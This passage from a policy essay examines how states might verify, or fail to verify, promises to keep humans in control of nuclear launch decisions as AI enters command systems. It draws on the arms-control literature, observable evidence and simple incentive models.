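Parallel declarations avoid the argument over definitions by letting each government use its own terms, but seven governments can then appear to agree when they do not. A common list of questions would reduce that risk. Each state could say who may order nuclear use, whether a person checks a warning before it reaches the leader, whether software can send a launch order, and what happens if the leader does not respond. A government could decline to answer any of them, but the others would see that it had declined.

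CNAS (2026) proposed in May that Washington and Beijing move their discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Those experts would be better at writing the questions than presidents, who have little time for it.

### Why software resists inspection

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, since silos take months to build and stay in place. Software is harder to verify because satellites can't see it and an engineer can replace it soon after an inspection.

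Reading the code might do little to verify human control either, because inspectors cannot tell from a learned model's parameters how it will respond to a signal it has never seen. The most important property is whether an officer can refuse to act on an alarm. That depends on her orders, her training and how the last officer who refused was treated, none of which is in the code.

Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a similar problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. Britain and Norway built a device for this that measures radiation and shows only a green or a red light. The nearest equivalent for software is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a program and changes if anyone alters it. A state could hand over the fingerprint and keep the program secret. Years later, for example after an accident, it could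 prove that it had not rewritten the program since. But the fingerprint does not show what the program does, or whether that program is the one running in the bunker.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, addresses the more general difficulty, and Perry World House cites it among its obstacles. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare, even though they save both sides money, because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help the other side attack it. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of their cases, the government exposed itself to its enemies by admitting weapons inspectors.

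Put formally, let $T_c$ be the least transparency that would reveal cheating, and $T_s$ the most a state can allow before it becomes unsafe. An agreement is possible only if

$$T_c \leq T_s$$

For missile silos, the transparency needed to verify compliance ($T_c$) is low because satellites can already observe them, and the transparency a state can safely tolerate ($T_s$) is fairly high if it also has submarines. Nuclear command software is close to the worst case. Inspectors would need to see nearly all of it to rule out a hidden automatic mode, and a rival with that much access would learn how to blind or deceive the system. China, with its smaller arsenal, would reach its limit at a lower level of transparency. This trade-off gives Beijing and Moscow a defensible reason to refuse inspection, even if they intend to keep their word.

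Perry World House lists governments' wish to stay flexible in the early stages of adopting a technology as another obstacle, and cites *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies*, a 2026 article by Justin Canfil. A government that does not yet know what its nuclear command software can do has a reason to wait, because it cannot tell what it would give up by accepting a restriction. It knows even less about its rival's software. Waiting can also make a restriction harder to accept, because by the time the answers are clear, the armed forces may have bought the system, trained their crews on it and classified the details, leaving the government with more to give up and more secrets to protect.

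That is an argument for settling some rules early, and now may be a fairly good time. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. If they are right, the United States could accept such rules without having to dismantle much.

### What outsiders could see

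A rival who cannot read the code can still watch the people and weapons around it.

| Evidence | What it might reveal | How a state could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published law and doctrine | Who may order nuclear use, and any standing orders | Issue secret orders that differ |
| Staffing and training | Whether crews still stand watch and learn to question alarms | Keep the crews but expect them to approve everything |
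| Exercises | How long people take between a simulated warning and an order | Stage a slow exercise |
| Budgets and contracts | What software the forces are buying | Buy it secretly or under another name |
| Storage and alert levels | Whether crews must fit warheads before a launch | Hide a few weapons that are ready to fire |

A state's published nuclear doctrine can't prove that it keeps humans in control, but it can show that the state does not intend to, or wants others to think it does not. North Korea, for example, published a clause on automatic strikes, and outsiders have argued about its meaning ever since.

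Staffing is good evidence of whether people or machines carry out launches, but poor evidence of whether machines give advice. A state that replaced its launch crews with a machine would need fewer officers, barracks and training courses, and foreign intelligence services might notice. If the same state installed the hypothetical system that merges warnings and ranks options, outsiders would see almost no change, because the same officers would still come to work and only their screens would be different.

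Exercises can help show that human control is missing. If a state's launch orders regularly followed a simulated warning within seconds, a rival listening to its radio traffic could conclude that nobody was deliberating. A gap of ten minutes would be much weaker evidence that people were deliberating, because a program can be set to wait that long.

A state could also invite observers to watch its officers reject a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival starts out 80 per cent sure that the officers really can reject one. An honest state would pass a demonstration 95 per cent of the time, and a dishonest state that had rehearsed it would pass 80 per cent of the time. After a successful show, the rival's confidence should be

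$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

which is hardly worth the airfare. If the observers could plant a false alarm of their own, without warning, a dishonest state might pass only 10 per cent of the time, and the rival's confidence would rise to 97 per cent. No government would agree to this, because anyone who knows how to plant a convincing false alarm also knows how to cause a panic or hide a real attack. The more a test would prove, the more dangerous it is to allow.

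Warhead storage and missile alert levels are probably the best available evidence of whether a leader will have time to think, and a rival can learn more from them than from a promise about algorithms. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, satellites can detect some of the work of fitting them. The United States and Russia could not offer this assurance for the missiles they keep on high alert without changing how they deter each other, and submarines at sea are hard for anyone to check.

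The people who run these systems may eventually talk about them, as some who worked on Perimeter did. A government planning to cheat has to consider that risk, but its rivals can't rely on such disclosures.

### Whether an uncheckable promise helps

A promise needs less checking if breaking it brings little benefit. Say that a state gains $g$ from secretly breaking its promise and loses $c$ if others find out, and that they find out with probability $p$. Cheating does not pay if

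$$p > \frac{g}{g + c}$$

If the harm from being caught would be nine times the gain from cheating, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state from cheating. If the harm and the gain are equal, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. This calculation does not cover a government that expects never to suffer the harm, but it helps to sort the proposals. Most states would gain little from a secret automatic launch system, since it could not deter adversaries who did not know about it, though a state that feared losing its leadership in a first strike might still want one. A state can, however, benefit from secret decision-support software that speeds up its planning, so it would be tempted to keep using it.

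Leaders also have personal reasons to keep the Lima promise. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than others to delegate consequential decisions to anyone or anything else. If so, they would largely keep the promise without outside enforcement, at least until faster missiles or worse relations change a successor's mind.

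Supporters can also argue that a promise helps people inside a government oppose new automatic functions. An officer, a lawyer or a member of Congress can cite it without having to inspect another country's facilities. This would work better in Washington, London or Paris than in Pyongyang. It would still give rivals some protection, because the software most likely to start a war by mistake is software that the state's own officers have failed to question.

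One objection to such promises is that they give false comfort because they don't address the most serious risks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the Lima agreement "an important starting point" in a speech in September 2026. But *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan 2026) suggests that the most serious risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, and from AI that increasingly acts for them. Much of this software would belong to conventional forces and intelligence agencies, outside the nuclear command system. A promise about launch authority would not cover it, and even the 2022 wording would do so only if someone recognised it as "critical". According to an article in War on the Rocks, preventing AI from taking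 over the weapons does little about the real risks of an unintended launch.

Four days before the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had similarly complained that the main initiatives did not deal adequately with decision-support systems. The critics are right about this gap, but it is less clear that anyone has taken comfort from the promise of human control. Scharre and Depp describe the promise as a first step, and Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient. The risk is that legislators and voters will hear that humans are in charge and assume the problem is solved, though no one appears to have measured whether they do. Clinton used detargeting to reassure American audiences, which gives some mild reason for concern.

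A government can lower this risk by saying what its promise leaves out. It can also address the gap without waiting for other states. The lack of verification matters less here than in most arms control, where a state that scraps missiles while its rival cheats may end up weaker. Putting an officer with real authority between a state's warning software and its leader leaves the leader a minute or two less to decide, but it makes the state less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its rival does the same.
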